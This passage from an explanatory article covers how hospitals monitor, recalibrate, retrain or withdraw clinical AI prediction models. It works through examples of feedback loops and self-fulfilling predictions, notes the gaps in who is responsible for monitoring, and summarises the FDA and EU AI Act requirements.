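| Restrict use | Errors concentrated in an identifiable group | Enough to confirm which group | Denies that group any benefit from the model |
| Have the model abstain | Individual cases unlike the training data | None to flag unusual cases, some to set the threshold | Sends the hardest cases to busy staff |
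| Withdraw the model | Serious harm and no quick repair | None for a precautionary suspension | Removes a model that may still do more good than harm |

Recalibration can be as simple as multiplying all the predicted odds by one factor. If the change is a pure label shift, the prior correction gives this factor from the old and new prevalence. Otherwise, operators have to estimate it from outcomes. If each patient has about a 10% risk of the outcome, a factor estimated from 200 labelled patients has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 times in either direction. With 2,000 patients, the margin is about 1.16 times. A correction based on 200 patients can therefore be worse than no correction if the original error was small.

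Retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, as it did in the Toronto hospital study. Guan and colleagues point out that this also affects future patients who resemble the older cases. For example, a model updated during an epidemic might become worse at recognising a rare disease it used to detect. Keeping some older cases in the new training data reduces the risk, as does leaving important parts of the model unchanged. Developers should also test the new version on both old and recent cases before replacing the previous one.

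Abstaining helps only if someone else can handle the difficult cases. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of the least familiar fifth of cases and on 5% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. If it abstains on the unfamiliar fifth and doctors are wrong on 15% of those cases, the overall rate falls to 7%. If the doctors are overloaded and are wrong on 35%, it rises to 11%.

Whether to withdraw a model depends on how patients would fare without it, which hospitals often do not know. HealthDay (2026) describes a study in which only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports recalls for 5.8% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, but this figure covers every kind of fault.

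### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

The labels used to investigate an alarm can mislead because doctors act on a model's predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors may then prevent the low blood pressure with fluids and hydrocortisone.

Suppose such a model gives 100 of 1,000 patients a 40% risk and the other 900 a 2% risk. Both figures are correct for patients who receive usual care. Once doctors start using the model, they treat the 100 high-risk patients early, which halves their risk:

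| | Before doctors use the model | While doctors use it |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 high-risk patients | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| High-risk predictions followed by an event | 40% | 20% |
| Events that occur in the high-risk group | 69% | 53% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The model seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two, and its AUROC has dropped by 0.09. Yet early treatment has prevented 20 events, and the model still correctly predicts what would happen without it. A monitor that tracked calibration would raise an alarm, and staff would find nothing wrong with the inputs. They might well conclude that the disease had changed. (The Brier score improves slightly, from 0.042 to 0.038, because events are rarer.)

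Records of who saw each prediction and what treatment followed can show that this may be happening. The size of the effect is hard to estimate from these records because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, which makes untreated patients an unfair comparison.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses a more reliable method, in which some patients receive care without the model so that their outcomes show the risk under ordinary practice. In the example, estimating the untreated risk of high-risk patients with a standard error of 5 points takes about 100 of them, and about 20 of those would have an event that early treatment would have prevented. A hospital can more easily justify withholding the model when it does not yet know whether acting on the predictions helps.

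*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can harm patients through the decisions it prompts and still rank them well by risk. Suppose a model predicts death, and doctors withhold a useful treatment from the 100 high-risk patients because they expect it to fail. If 60 of these patients die instead of 40, the AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.86, so a monitor that tracked only the AUROC would show an improvement. A calibration monitor would raise an alarm, because the model predicted a 40% risk and 60% of the patients died. But staff might conclude that the model was underestimating the risk and raise its predictions.

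The same paper argues that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. In the sepsis example, the high-risk predictions could remain calibrated only if early treatment had no effect on the patients' risk. Hospitals therefore need to monitor patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. A simple before-and-after comparison of outcomes can still mislead, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

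### When retraining makes the next version worse

If developers retrain the sepsis model on the new outcomes, it will predict a 20% risk for the high-risk patients. Doctors who treat early only when the predicted risk is above 30% will then stop treating these patients early, and the number of events in the group will return to 40. A third version, trained on those outcomes, will predict 40% again, and early treatment will resume. The versions could alternate indefinitely, although neither the disease nor the patients have changed.

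*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term "naive model replacement" for replacing a model with one retrained on patients whose doctors saw the old model's predictions. The new model correctly describes the risk of those patients, but doctors will use it to decide how to treat patients who have not yet had any treatment.

The best-known study of the problem is *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, a simulation by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues. It used 130,000 critical-care admissions from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). The models predicted death and acute kidney injury. The study simulated three situations: retraining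 a model already in use, creating a new model after another had been in use, and using two models at once.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the simulated models could impair their own performance and that of other models. A hospital that introduces a successful kidney-injury model can therefore worsen the performance of its mortality model, even if it never retrains either. Treatment that prevents kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the relation between early symptoms and death changes.

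The amount of harm in this simulation depends on assumptions about how often doctors follow the predictions and how well treatment works. The simulation is good evidence that the problem can occur with realistic patient data, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in hospitals. The Toronto replay could not have detected the problem because its model did not influence the patients whose outcomes the researchers used to update it. Any benefit from updating in that study may therefore be larger than it would be in a hospital where doctors act on the model's predictions.

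In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the patients affected by predictions. Developers could then retrain on patients whose care the model did not influence, provided these patients are similar to the others. Developers could also build a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without a given treatment. This accounts for the effect of treatment directly, but it requires either a randomised trial or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

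### Who acts on an alarm

Somebody must have the time and authority to carry out all these steps. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, including ten clinical informaticists, three clinicians, three computer scientists and five specialists in law or ethics. Nearly all of them knew that models deteriorate, but the researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan at any interviewee's institution.

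The interviewees often said that someone else should do the monitoring. One computer scientist doubted that it was a machine-learning researcher's job and thought hospital IT teams were too burdened with old software. Another interviewee said that relying on doctors to catch the errors was like leaving a goalkeeper alone on the pitch. A third recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months. The errors were discovered only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

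Owens and colleagues attribute part of this to "strategic ignorance", because institutions may avoid liability for harms they do not know about. The interviews are consistent with both that and a simpler explanation, a shortage of money and staff. The sample was small, the researchers found some participants through personal contacts, and all the participants did some academic research, so the results may not represent ordinary hospitals. One interviewee suggested copying laboratory medicine, where US hospitals must appoint a director responsible for checking tests locally.

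Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a surveillance plan, citing a review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *NPJ Digital Medicine* (October 2024). That review examined the public approval summaries of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and 62 of the summaries included a prospective study for surveillance after approval. The figure therefore measures only what the summaries disclosed. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it there, and some planned studies may never have taken place.

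### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, a manufacturer may need new authorisation before significantly changing an AI device. It can avoid this for changes it has foreseen by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Rotalinti and colleagues say the plan should also include a way to reverse updates that worsen performance.

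The plan is optional, and few manufacturers have used it so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans reported for 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. A plan can let a manufacturer recalibrate quickly for a new scanner, but it does not cover a change that nobody anticipated.

In its January 2021 action plan, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*, the FDA expected "real-world performance monitoring by manufacturers". In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, a request that creates no new duties. The American Hospital Association argued for monitoring in proportion to risk, according to 24x7, and commenters covered by MedTech Dive asked the FDA to consider burdens on patients such as extra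 appointments and delayed care.

In the European Union, Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act adds a similar duty for high-risk AI systems, which are likely to include most AI medical devices. Manufacturers may combine the two monitoring systems.

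The AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to take effect in stages up to August 2027, but an amending law has postponed them. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, which should include medical devices.

Article 26 of the AI Act will also require hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider if they find a risk. These duties matter because a manufacturer may have no access to the patient outcomes needed to confirm that performance has fallen.
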